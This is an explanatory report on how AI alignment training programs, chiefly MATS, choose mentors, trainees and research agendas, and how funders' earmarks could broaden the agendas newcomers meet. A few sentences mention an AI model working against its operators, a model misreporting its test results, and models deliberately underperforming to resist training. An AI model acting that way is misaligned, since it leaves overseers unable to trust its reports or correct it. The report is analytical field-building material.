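# Interventions to broaden the research agendas newcomers meet during mentored training in AI alignment

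## How mentored training works and why a newcomer may meet only one agenda

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It overlaps heavily with AI safety, which the research group Arb's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* defines as technical work to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Researchers disagree about what makes alignment hard, so the field has several competing agendas, or lines of research, each with its own picture of the problem, methods and open questions. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network is computing internally. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its operators, and design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway. Agent foundations,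 which is closer to mathematics and philosophy, aims to define notions such as agency and optimization precisely enough to reason about very capable systems. Researchers working on debate have AI systems argue against each other, betting that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. People working on different agendas can disagree about whether the same result is central or irrelevant.

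Most newcomers enter the field through a short program in which an established researcher, the mentor, supervises their work on the mentor's own agenda. These newcomers are called trainees here, though programs also use "scholar" or "fellow". How many agendas a trainee gets to know depends on a few decisions, most of which other people make before the trainee arrives.

### From application to symposium

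The program with the fullest published records is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which operates in Berkeley and London. For summer 2026, MATS announced 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research with 120 trainees and 100 mentors, its largest round up to then. It divides the work into tracks, broad research areas such as theory or policy and governance, and divides each track into streams. In each stream, one or more mentors and their trainees work on a shared agenda. For the autumn round, scheduled for September 28 to December 4, MATS kept this structure and added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organizations.

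About 2,200 people applied for the summer round, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the process. In the first stage, they picked tracks and took a screening test that a language model graded. In the second, a language model scored their materials against rubrics, and roughly 600 of the best scorers advanced. Applicants chose particular streams only in the third stage, and the mentors of those streams then reviewed and ranked the applicants. About 120 people got offers.

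Applicants can apply to any number of streams within the tracks that advance them. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* briefly describes the last step, a matching process that combines the streams' rankings of applicants with the applicants' rankings of streams and yields a single offer. Even if an applicant would be happy in any of four streams and the mentors of all four would take them, they join only one.

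The next step is choosing a project, and mentors differ in how much freedom they give trainees. In summer 2026, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and left the tactics to the trainees. The mentor of an AI control stream offered several projects and was open to other ideas. In an agent foundations stream, the mentor planned to discuss his current research and the trainees' interests, then settle on a topic by week 2. In all three, the agenda came with the stream, and trainees' choices concerned only the project within it.

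Around the midpoint, trainees submit a research plan. In the winter 2023-24 round, the plan had to identify the risk from AI that motivated the work, explain how the research might reduce that risk, and give concrete steps for carrying out the project (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). The program closes with a symposium, where trainees present their research to one another and to people from the wider field.

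After the first twelve weeks, trainees can continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the two milestones, the plan and the presentation. In January 2026, MATS said about 75% of trainees continue, and estimated that about 60% of trainees' total time in the program falls in the extension. Since the extension usually continues the collaboration from the first twelve weeks, a match that MATS makes in spring can determine what a trainee works on well into the following year.

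### The order of decisions

The number of places in the winter 2023-24 round depended on funding, which depended in part on how enthusiastic funders were about that round's mentors, as Rocket and colleagues acknowledged. A program that takes on a mentor whom funders find unconvincing therefore risks having less money and fewer places, even if nobody forbids the choice.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described the funders' part more fully on the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026. He said that in the early years he talked a good deal with grant managers at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) about the research they wanted to support. He also studied how the funder made decisions, and formed a mentor selection committee from experts it did or would consult. The funder liked the system and gave more money. The host, Jacob Haimes, suggested that this came close to choosing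 mentors according to which research could get funding. Kidd disagreed, saying that MATS had not consulted Coefficient Giving about mentors for at least two and a half years, though some other funders had been more selective about the research they would support. Both men can be right, because a funder has little need to veto mentors if the committee advising on them is made up of experts it would have consulted itself.

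In *MATS Mentor Selection*, Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd described the selection of mentors, trainees and projects as a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks expert advisors, the advisors pick mentors, the mentors pick trainees, and the trainees often pick projects, with MATS staff overseeing each step. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) surveyed the summer 2023 round and found that about a quarter of trainees had total creative control over their research direction, another quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the other half fell in between. In the following round, the most common answer was that the mentor had "shaped" the research.

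Trainees use their own judgment about agendas at two points. They first choose which streams to apply to, usually without having worked in any of them. They later choose a project, but by then the agenda is already set.

The main reason Rocket and colleagues gave for MATS starting from mentors is that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Kidd said more generally on the podcast that MATS defers at each step to whoever knows the relevant area, because its own staff cannot assess every branch of the field.

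Mentors' time is also scarce. Of the mentors who answered the winter 2023-24 survey, 74% said that mentoring had cut into the same research projects they pursued outside MATS, and 95% said that one more trainee would have slowed their own work. Because supervision takes time from mentors' research, staff preferred to risk turning away a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one, and the mentor who will supervise the applicant is best placed to tell the two apart. This approach also reflects a view about how people learn research. In a forum comment, Kidd wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires apprenticeship, including "illegible knowledge transfer", which means passing on know-how that nobody has managed to write down.

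### What a mentor passes on

In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, observed that almost every attempt to train new conceptual researchers, who work on how to frame the alignment problem, relied on mentorship by existing ones. He complained that newcomers trained this way take in their mentor's "ontological commitments" along with such know-how. These are assumptions about what the problem consists of and what would count as progress on it. Because newcomers absorb them while still forming a first picture of the field, it is hard to set them aside later and explore a very different approach. Shimi called MATS an "accelerated PhD", a way of producing more researchers for agendas that already exist.

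A trainee who spends her first summer on interpretability learns to ask what a network is computing and to take a proposal seriously when it concerns the network's internals. A trainee in AI control learns to treat the network as a possible adversary and to ask what it could do without being caught. If both hear of a model that misreported its own test results, the first wants to look inside the model and the second wants a better monitor, though neither has consciously chosen between the two agendas.

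Shimi offered no measurements, and he had a stake in the diagnosis because the post announced Refine, his own program for people without an established mentor's agenda. Selection could also explain any resemblance between trainees and their mentors. Trainees apply to streams that already interest them, and mentors select for fit, so a trainee may share the mentor's outlook on the first day. Because selection and mentors' influence look the same at the end of a program, telling them apart would require a record of what trainees thought before they started.

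In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023), MATS responds to the closely related concern that trainees defer to their mentors and stop examining important assumptions. Staff tell trainees to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn the mentor's model thoroughly without taking it on trust. Each trainee must also spell out a threat model in their research plan. According to the post, trainees have far more contact with their peers than with mentors, and several had switched mentors during the program when their interests diverged.

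These measures seem well suited to reducing deference, which a trainee can notice and correct. It is less clear that they address what Shimi described, because a trainee can argue with a mentor every week, and even win, while still arguing entirely in the mentor's terms. The switches are better evidence that a first match need not be final, although the published account gives their number only as "several".

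A different reply is that trainees come for the apprenticeship. In winter 2023-24 they rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% named it the most valuable part of the program. The share is higher among those who chose a part, because 15 of the 61 respondents did not choose one. Those who chose something other than mentorship usually chose the cohort of peers. The summer 2023 results were similar, with an average rating of 8.0 and 61% of trainees attributing at least half the value of the program to their mentor.

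In the written comments from the winter survey, one trainee said the mentor's advice about research directions had been consistently good, and that the work would have been far less valuable without it. Another, whose mentor stayed out of the details, thought this was great for intellectual freedom but would have liked more involvement. So the steering that worried Shimi is part of what trainees value, and some would probably miss it if a program took it away.

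The ratings are weak evidence for or against breadth. A trainee can judge the mentor she had, but has little basis for comparing that mentor's agenda with one she never tried. A trainee who had completely adopted her mentor's view of the problem would presumably rate that mentor highly.

### Cohort breadth and individual exposure

A program can cover many research agendas while each trainee meets very few of them. *Cohort breadth* is the number of agendas represented across all trainees in one round. *Individual exposure* is the number of agendas a single trainee meets closely enough to judge.

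In a program where ten mentors work on ten different agendas and each supervises three trainees, cohort breadth is ten. If trainees work only with their own mentor, individual exposure may be one for all thirty. Hiring an eleventh mentor with an eleventh agenda raises cohort breadth to eleven but doesn't change the exposure of the original thirty. In a smaller program with three agendas, where every trainee spends four weeks on each, cohort breadth is only three, but every trainee's exposure is also three. Spreading the same twelve weeks over ten agendas would leave six working days for each, which is hardly enough to set up an experiment, let alone form a view of the agenda behind it.

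The number of mentors a trainee has is a poor guide to how many research agendas they meet. In summer 2026 one MATS stream placed trainees at the Alignment Research Center, a small group in Berkeley that works on mathematical explanations of neural network behavior. Most trainees there could expect to work on multiple projects, and some with multiple mentors, but all the projects fell within the center's one research program. A trainee's closest colleagues often work on the same agenda too. In provisional figures for winter 2024-25, the median trainee shared a mentor with two others.

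The number of agendas in a cohort doesn't show how evenly people are spread across them. The mentors of the winter 2023-24 round represented ten research agendas, but 52% of the presentations at its symposium featured interpretability.

Trainees do learn something about other agendas, but not necessarily enough to judge them. In the same round, they rated their breadth of knowledge 1.93 points higher on a ten-point scale by the end, a larger gain than they reported for technical depth (1.53) or research taste (1.35). But MATS uses "breadth" to mean general familiarity with the field, its organizations and its tools. A trainee can gain that without ever trying an agenda's methods on a problem and watching them fail, which is often how researchers find out whether they believe in an agenda.

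### Where a program can intervene

Programs and funders have tried or proposed five kinds of intervention. They act at different points in the order of decisions, and this largely determines which of the two quantities they can change.

| Intervention | Decision it acts on | What it can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarks: money a funder reserves for a named research area | Which research gets funding | Cohort breadth |
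| Recruiting mentors from underrepresented agendas | Which mentors the program takes | Cohort breadth |
| Several mentors for each trainee, through pooled streams, co-mentors (second supervisors on a project) or rotations (short trials with several mentors before committing to one) | Which mentor a trainee works with, and when that choice becomes final | Individual exposure |
| A scoping phase: time to choose a question before anyone fixes a project, with no mentor setting the direction | Who sets the question, and when | Individual exposure, and cohort breadth if trainees start something new |
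| Seminars, discussion groups and shared housing across streams | How trainees spend their time outside the project | Individual exposure, at less depth |

Earmarks and mentor recruitment affect a trainee only by changing which streams the trainee can choose. A new agent foundations stream gives every applicant one more option, but an applicant who joins an interpretability stream may see no more of agent foundations than before. Assigning a second mentor helps only if that mentor introduces a second agenda, and the Alignment Research Center example shows that this doesn't always happen.

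A scoping phase changes the order of decisions, since the trainee looks for a question before taking on anyone's agenda. The trainee still needs some supervision, and Shimi's solution in Refine was a generalist mentor, who gives feedback across agendas and does not recruit for one of their own. Seminars and shared housing do not change these decisions. A program can add them without renegotiating with funders or mentors, but the trainee still spends the working week on one mentor's project.

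## Recruiting mentors from underrepresented agendas

MATS wanted a mix of agendas well before it had a method for getting one. Rocket and colleagues explain that for winter 2023-24 it aimed for a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that the program would still contribute something if several agendas turned out to be dead ends. The executive team read would-be mentors' expressions of interest and considered, among other things, what trusted experts thought of an agenda and whether it could start a new paradigm if the field needed one. The team also worried that, with about 60 trainees in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, MATS could unintentionally skew the whole field by taking on too many mentors of one kind.

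The cohort was still lopsided. According to Ryan Kidd's comment on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, 44% of trainees worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they tend to behave), and 17% on oversight and control. Another 8% worked on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. The remaining 10% worked on other topics.

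The choice of mentors only partly explains this. MATS was short of money that winter, and the executive team gave each place to the mentor for whom one more trainee seemed most valuable. An experienced mentor could therefore get a fourth trainee before a newer mentor got one. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, ran a month of remote training for 30 people and took ten of them into the main program. Those ten made up about a sixth of the cohort and more than a third of its interpretability trainees. A program that allocates places this way could recruit a mentor for every agenda and still have nearly half its trainees working on one.

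### Measuring the spread

Simply counting agendas hides the problem, because an agenda with two trainees counts as much as one with 28. Ecologists have the same difficulty with rare species, and often use an effective number instead. Applied to agendas, it is:

effective number of agendas = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is an agenda's share of the trainees, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum is over all agendas. The result is exactly 5 if five agendas have equal shares, and close to 1 if one of the five has nearly all the trainees.

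If the unlabeled 10% in winter 2023-24 was a single group, the values of −p ln p are 0.361 for interpretability, 0.309 for evaluations, 0.301 for oversight and control, 0.202 for agent foundations, 0.105 for formal verification and 0.230 for the remainder. They add up to about 1.51, and exp(1.51) is about 4.5, so the six groups were about as diverse as 4.5 groups of equal size. The main uncertainty is the remainder. If it was five agendas with 2% each, the result rises to 5.3.

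Interpretability could give up ten percentage points of its share, or about six of the 63 places. If half of these went to evaluations and half to oversight and control, the effective number would rise from 4.5 to 4.8. If they were split equally between agent foundations and formal verification instead, it would rise to 5.3, because an extra place raises the effective number most when it goes to an agenda with few places.

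MATS planned something closer to the first option. Mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers neural networks, had featured in 37% of trainees' talks. Rocket and colleagues said MATS would reduce that share and increase the shares of evaluations, control and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check. That may well have been the right choice. The formula doesn't account for how promising an agenda is, and it treats evaluations and control as no more alike than interpretability and agent foundations, which few researchers would accept. MATS also planned to bring in governance mentors and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors.

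### How MATS chose mentors for winter 2024-25

*MATS Mentor Selection* reports that 87 people applied to mentor in winter 2024-25. Together they expected to take about 223 trainees, but MATS was planning for 80, so the board had to be selective.

Staff listed about 100 potential advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of large AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers, so funders had some say over the mentor list. Most advisors concentrated on mentor applicants in areas they knew. They could rate each applicant from 1 to 10, suggest a minimum and an ideal number of trainees, and note their confidence and any conflict of interest. The median applicant got four reviews, and all but one, who had applied late, got at least three.

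MATS then looked mainly at the average ratings, adjusting for confidence and conflicts. It generally accepted everyone rated 7 or above. It also accepted some applicants rated between 5 and 7 for the sake of research diversity, partly to counter biases it suspected in its own panel. When choosing mentors for neglected areas, it paid special attention to ratings from advisors who specialized in those areas.

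The last two rules matter when most advisors doubt an applicant's whole agenda. Suppose a specialist in a small agenda gives an applicant a 9, and three advisors from neighboring fields, who doubt the agenda, each give a 5. The average is 6, so a simple cut-off at 7 would reject the applicant, along with every other applicant whose agenda most advisors doubt. With a middle band and extra attention to specialists, the applicant could still be admitted because of the specialist's 9.

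Assessing applicants' approaches depends on having specialists, and the panel had only one advisor who worked on agent foundations. Most advisors listed several fields. Six worked on some kind of interpretability and six on control or red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. If the agent foundations specialist disliked an applicant's approach, no other specialist in the field was there to disagree. Agent foundations researchers often disagree about which formalisms are worth pursuing, so relying on one reader is risky.

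MATS accepted one very prominent researcher who expressed interest after the mentor list was supposed to be final. Some mentors took fewer trainees than MATS had offered them, so staff gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on the waiting list. They chose people from the waiting list by their ratings and by whether they would add to research diversity. The round ended up with 77 trainees.

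### Which tracks gained

*MATS Mentor Selection* sorts applicants, mentors and trainees into five tracks. The AI agency track covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and how AI systems could learn or form values.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Trainees | Trainees per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
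| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

Interpretability's share fell the most, from 28% of applicants to 18% of accepted mentors. Hostility to interpretability among the advisors is unlikely to explain the drop, since half of them worked on it themselves. Oversight and control rose from 21% of applicants to 29% of mentors, and evaluations from 16% to 21%. These were the areas MATS had said it wanted to expand. Governance and agency each made up 17% of applicants and 16% of mentors, so their shares barely changed at this stage.

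Governance and agency lost share when MATS distributed the trainees. The average governance mentor got 1.3 trainees, while the average interpretability mentor got 2.6. Governance fell from 16% of mentors to 10% of trainees, and agency from 16% to 13%, while interpretability recovered to 23%. Some of this may have been the mentors' choice, since MATS considered how many trainees each of them wanted. Still, a program that measures its breadth by counting mentors will overestimate how broad its trainees' research is.

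Across these five tracks, the effective number is 4.90 for mentor applicants, 4.86 for mentors and 4.65 for trainees, out of a maximum of 5. A procedure with an explicit rule for diversity therefore produced a cohort slightly less even than the pool of mentor applicants. The cohort was probably still more even than the one in winter 2023-24, which had an effective number of 4.2 when formal verification is counted in the remainder to make five groups. The categories differ between the two years, so the comparison is rough, but the largest group shrank from 44% of trainees to 31%.

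How much of that improvement came from the diversity rule is hard to say. MATS did not report how many mentors entered through the band between 5 and 7, and a broader pool of applicants could have had much the same effect. (The cut-off at 7 might also help a researcher compare mentors who only just got in with those who only just missed.)

The new balance lasted at least into the next round. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS (2025) reported 57 mentors and 98 trainees. Excluding security posters, 33% of the posters at that round's symposium were on oversight and control, 22% on evaluations, 17% on interpretability, 14% on agency and 13% on governance.

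The track labels are an imperfect guide, though, because a track can keep its share of a cohort while fewer of its projects pursue the agenda that made it distinctive. Two of the nine agency posters, both supervised by Richard Ngo, set out to develop mathematical theories of agents and decisions. Another tested whether groups of coding models behave less ethically than a single model, and could easily have been listed under evaluations.

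### Can outsiders check the advisors?

At first MATS did not name its advisors. A commenter on *MATS Mentor Selection* objected that this gave outsiders very little to audit. The commenter thought outsiders could tell almost nothing about the advisors' judgment from knowing that some had worked at a large AI company or were interested in control, and that naming them would at least make particular people answerable for the results.

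MATS replied that it had promised advisors not to identify them without their consent. It compared this to anonymous peer review, in which people can assess their colleagues frankly without fearing reprisals. The integrity of that process depends on the editors, who in this case were MATS and its main funders. The commenter was not persuaded, pointing out that most peer review in the history of science was not anonymous, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be public.

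MATS later did more or less that. It named ten of the twelve; the other two had asked not to be named. It also named five advisors it had added for summer 2025, including Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton. Both have worked on how AI systems could cooperate with one another, one of the areas the panel had covered least.

Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Lewis Hammond, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda all advised on the summer 2025 round, and all five appear as mentors in the list of projects that MATS published for it. MATS ignored advisors' ratings of themselves and asked them to declare conflicts of interest. But an advisor who rates other applicants in their own field is still judging people who compete with them for places, or whose success would help their agenda. This is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who know an agenda best usually want to mentor in it. Outsiders couldn't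 have seen the overlap until the names came out, so the commenter had a point. They can now question who sits on the panel, but not particular decisions, because the individual ratings remain private.

### The search for governance mentors

A selection rule can't bring in mentors from a neglected area if none apply. MATS had this problem with AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI development. Kidd described the search for governance mentors in the comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. In winter 2022-23, MATS supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither took trainees past the initial training phase. For summer 2023, it approached seven handpicked governance and strategy researchers, and one was interested. It tried again for winter 2023-24, with little success.

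Before the summer 2024 round, MATS approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security and asked them to tell their networks. Seven more people expressed interest. Some of the seven may have been people MATS never contacted directly, so the apparent response rate of 28%, twice that of the year before, may be too high.

Kidd gave two explanations for the shortage. Other fellowships, including those at RAND and GovAI, were already making good use of the available mentors, and some governance researchers may have avoided MATS because of its links to alignment, which was in its name, and to the rationalist and longtermist scene in Berkeley.

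If the first explanation is right, recruiting mentors to one program can take them away from another. A governance researcher who mentors at MATS instead of at GovAI makes the MATS cohort broader, but trains no more governance researchers than before. Recruitment increases the number trained across the field only when the mentor would otherwise not have mentored at all. MATS asked its winter 2023-24 mentors what they would have done without the program, and some said they would have mentored somewhere else.

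The shortage then eased fairly quickly. MATS had at least four governance mentors in summer 2024. For the following winter, 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy, and MATS accepted six. By then enough people were willing to mentor, and MATS was limited either by how many of them its advisors rated highly enough or by how many places it had.

Some trainees also go on to become mentors. Eyon Jang was a trainee in summer 2025 and studied whether models can resist training by deliberately failing to explore. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists Jang as co-leader of a winter 2027 stream with Shi Feng. Lisa Thiergart, another former trainee, now co-leads a stream on systems security. Drawing mentors from former trainees puts small agendas at a disadvantage. An agenda with two trainees this year can gain at most two mentors from that cohort, while one with 28 can gain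 more even if most of them take other jobs. Recruiting mentors from outside can get a small agenda started, but it may take several rounds of recruiting before former trainees can take over the mentoring.

### Do trainees' interests come first?

The comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues also contain the best argument that MATS was too passive. The argument began with a survey before a career fair, in which the top three organizations that 23 trainees wanted to meet were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd thought this largely reflected the cohort's agendas, since many trainees were working on interpretability or oversight and control, and those companies had leading teams in both.

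Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, thought Kidd was treating the MATS cohort's research interests as a given when they were "a function of the program and its selection process". One would expect a program full of interpretability mentors to have a cohort full of people who want to do interpretability at a large company. His counterexample was ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, England, which had moved so far toward governance that two thirds of its fellows would work on governance or technical governance. (Technical governance develops the tools that rules about AI rely on, such as ways to verify what a data center is computing.) Akash wanted MATS to move much closer to ERA's mix, and admitted that his own job might bias him.

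Kidd replied by recounting the history of the governance search and said that available mentors were "clearly a limiting constraint". He added that programs like MATS mostly attract people who would have had technical careers anyway. But he had already conceded part of Akash's argument when he explained that trainees wanted to continue with their current agenda because they had come through a very selective process to work on it.

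Later figures from MATS can test part of this. In summer 2026, applicants ticked every track that interested them before anyone had reviewed their applications. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 76% of the 2,203 applicants ticked Empirical, the track for research using machine learning experiments, while 31% ticked Theory and 20% ticked Policy and Strategy. Among the 126 who received offers, 85% had ticked Empirical, 29% Theory and 13% Policy and Strategy. Someone who ticked Theory may also have ticked Empirical and joined an Empirical stream. With that caveat, most of the tilt toward empirical work was already in the applications, and selection added a little more.

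This shifts the disagreement to who applies, so it supports Kidd less than it seems to. Applicants know what sort of program MATS is, so someone who wants to work on governance may never have applied, and may have gone to ERA instead. We can't tell from the figures what the applicant pool would look like if MATS had spent five years as a governance program.

There is also some evidence that applicants are flexible. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted offers that summer, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 24 joined one they had ranked fourth or lower. This suggests that many applicants would rather join a less preferred stream than none. If so, adding streams in a neglected area would change what some of them work on. However, a fourth choice may involve the same agenda as the first, so those 24 people didn't necessarily change agendas.

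Akash seems right that a program largely determines the mix of interests in its cohort, as ERA's turn to governance shows. But Kidd was right that MATS could not change its mix in a single round, when it had asked seven people and found one mentor.

### Programs built around other areas

Small agendas can also have their own programs. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, now called Principles of Intelligence) looks to its trainees for new agendas. It recruits people who already study intelligent behavior in other fields, such as biology or the social sciences, and pairs them with alignment mentors. One of its early teams treated goal-directed behavior as a problem in dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time. The mentor knows the alignment problem and the trainee brings methods the mentor may never have used, so neither can give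 the other a finished agenda.

A specialized program can broaden the field even if its own cohort is narrow. ERA's turn to governance made its cohort less varied but gave people interested in governance more places to apply. However, newcomers have to know which program to apply to, and someone who has never heard of agent foundations is unlikely to pick a program devoted to it. A broad program can at least introduce such agendas to people who came for something else.

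In autumn 2026, MATS's Theory track included agent foundations. Abram Demski's stream studied when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another. Ngo's stream worked toward a theory of intelligence that covers agents modeling, threatening and merging with one another. The track also included the Alignment Research Center's work on explaining neural networks, and a stream on how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct.

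Theoretical work like this is harder to fit into a short program. MATS says that theory results usually take longer than empirical ones, and it expects many trainees to keep refining theirs after the program ends. This could hurt their applications for the extension, which are judged partly on a research plan written halfway through the program, when a theory project may have little to show. Suitable trainees are also scarce, so a program that finds a willing mentor in agent foundations may still struggle to find three people for that mentor to supervise. According to Demski's description, an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill, so a serious weakness in either substantially lowers it.

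### The seven tracks of late 2026

By late 2026 MATS had seven tracks, and its call for winter 2027 applicants featured three: founding and field-building, biosecurity, and policy and governance. Cost per trainee is no obstacle to growing the less technical tracks, because every trainee gets the same stipend and MATS allows up to $8,000 a month for computing in non-technical streams, compared with up to $16,000 in technical ones.

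MATS lists the streams in each track and does not break down its 100 or more mentors the same way. Counting the streams listed for winter 2027 in *Find your fit in AI safety research* gives the following:

| Track | Streams | Of these, also listed under Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 | (all) |
| Policy and Governance | 11 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 |
| Founding and Field-Building | 6 | 1 |
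| Theory | 6 | 4 |
| Strategy and Forecasting | 4 | 0 |
| Systems Security | 4 | 1 |

Many streams belong to more than one track, so the 74 entries cover only 56 different streams. Of these, 34 (61%) are in the Empirical track. Empirical's share of mentors may well be higher, because Anthropic's stream there has several mentors but counts once.

Governance has grown considerably since 2023, when it had one interested researcher. Theory is weaker than its six streams suggest, because four of them are also listed under Empirical and only Ngo's and the Alignment Research Center's are listed under Theory alone. Demski's stream was in the autumn track but is not on the winter list. An agenda with only one or two mentors can disappear from a program when one of them takes a season off, and selection procedures can do little to prevent this.

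The seven tracks also can't be counted as seven agendas, because MATS defines the Empirical track by its methods and includes in it interpretability, control, scalable oversight, evaluations, red-teaming and robustness. In winter 2024-25 several of these had their own tracks, so readers could easily see how far interpretability had shrunk. The 2026 list of tracks would look the same even if interpretability grew back to 44% of trainees. Anyone who wants to follow cohort breadth over time now has to classify the streams, or preferably the trainees' projects, one by one.

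Recruiting mentors from underrepresented agendas changes which places a program offers, but does little for trainees who don't take the new places. If MATS had moved six places from interpretability to agent foundations in winter 2023-24, six trainees would have spent ten weeks on a different problem. The other 57 would have had the same mentors and projects, plus informal contact with a few more people who could tell them about agent foundations.

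## Money reserved for neglected areas

In December 2023, a commenter complained that MATS's summer round had neglected speculative agendas. A third of the final projects were evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability. Ryan Kidd defended the mix, but added that the choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He wrote that MATS largely shared those preferences but was looking for a wider range of funders so it could make more speculative bets.

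MATS turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor in that round, so vetoes can't explain much of its mix of research agendas. MATS lacked money, so it rationed places among its mentors. A funder who cared about agent foundations could have changed the mix just by paying for more places in that area.

Many funds accept proposals in an area without reserving money for it. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million, but applicants from all 21 areas competed for the same money. If reviewers tend to prefer quick experiments, a slow theoretical agenda can get very little even when it is on the list.

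### How the money reaches a newcomer

A funder can pay for a mentor's time, a trainee's place, or the work a trainee does afterwards.

A funder could pay for a mentor's time by covering part of their salary, or by funding an assistant to keep the mentor's own research going. This gives trainees a stream that would otherwise not exist. The mentor may well stop supervising when the grant ends, but the people already trained keep what they learned, and some may become mentors themselves.

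Funding a place covers a trainee's stipend, housing and computing. It can work as soon as the next round, but only if a suitable mentor has room for another trainee. When the money runs out, the program has to cut the place or find other funding.

Grants for work after training don't add streams or places, but they can affect which streams people apply to. Someone choosing between interpretability and agent foundations may reasonably ask which one could support them in two years. The grants can be small. One paid for five weeks of Robert Long's research on AI consciousness, time he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Grantmakers tend to remember such cases better than the five-week grants that produced little. When a grant ends, a researcher on a small agenda probably has fewer other potential employers.

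Earmarked money can also leak into other areas. About five of the 63 MATS trainees in winter 2023-24 worked on agent foundations. Suppose MATS paid for them from its general budget, and a funder then reserved money for eight agent foundations places. MATS could charge the existing five to the new grant and spend the savings on interpretability. Agent foundations would gain three places, although the funder had paid for eight. In general, if the program can move its other money freely:

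places gained = max(0, min(E, M) − B)

Here E is the number of places the earmark pays for, M is the number mentors in the area can supervise, and B is the number the program would have funded anyway. If the funder instead requires its places to be added to the existing ones, the gain becomes min(E, M − B). If mentors can supervise ten trainees, that would be five places, and any further gain would require more mentors.

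### What funders have offered

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set out to support neglected research. It said in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts research questions by academic discipline, so that researchers from other fields can find the ones they might be able to answer.

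The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included governments, AI companies and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. It later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average award was therefore about £450,000.

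Little of this money could go directly to a trainee. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed people just beginning to explore alignment, but asked each team for expertise and a track record. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. Grants could pay PhD students for their work on a project but could not cover training, and students could lead a project only if their university employed them.

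When an applicant asked whether grants would go only to the listed priority areas, UK AISI answered that it was open to other innovative topics relevant to AI safety. The money was tied to alignment and control as a whole. Any agenda within them was eligible, but none had a reserved share.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* is much closer to an earmark for newcomers. It supports current and incoming PhD students who study cooperation problems involving AI systems, usually several systems with different objectives. Fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. This year the foundation will not pay tuition or living costs. The fellowship can help a student who already has a salary and wants to work on cooperative AI, but it is hardly enough to persuade someone to change direction.

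Other recent calls name quite different areas. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which has an October 2026 deadline, covers topics that the institute considered largely neglected and believed it was well placed to fund. They include community-owned computing hardware, insurance against AI risks, and whole-brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain in software. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* set aside about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, offered credits on the company's own model-training service for safety research on models with downloadable weights.

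| Funder | What the money is tied to | Usual size | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Alignment and control | £50,000 to £1 million per project | Researchers with a host organization; most PhD students only as collaborators |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Cooperation problems involving AI | $7,600 a year, plus equipment | Current and incoming PhD students |
| Foresight Institute | Local computing, coordination and accountability, and science driven by AI | $30,000 to $100,000 | Individuals and organizations, with priority for proven teams |
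| Astralis Foundation | Middle powers and AI | $100,000 to $2 million | Researchers, writers, builders and conveners |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Safety of open-weight models | Up to $50,000 in credits | People with a safety project that could use the credits |

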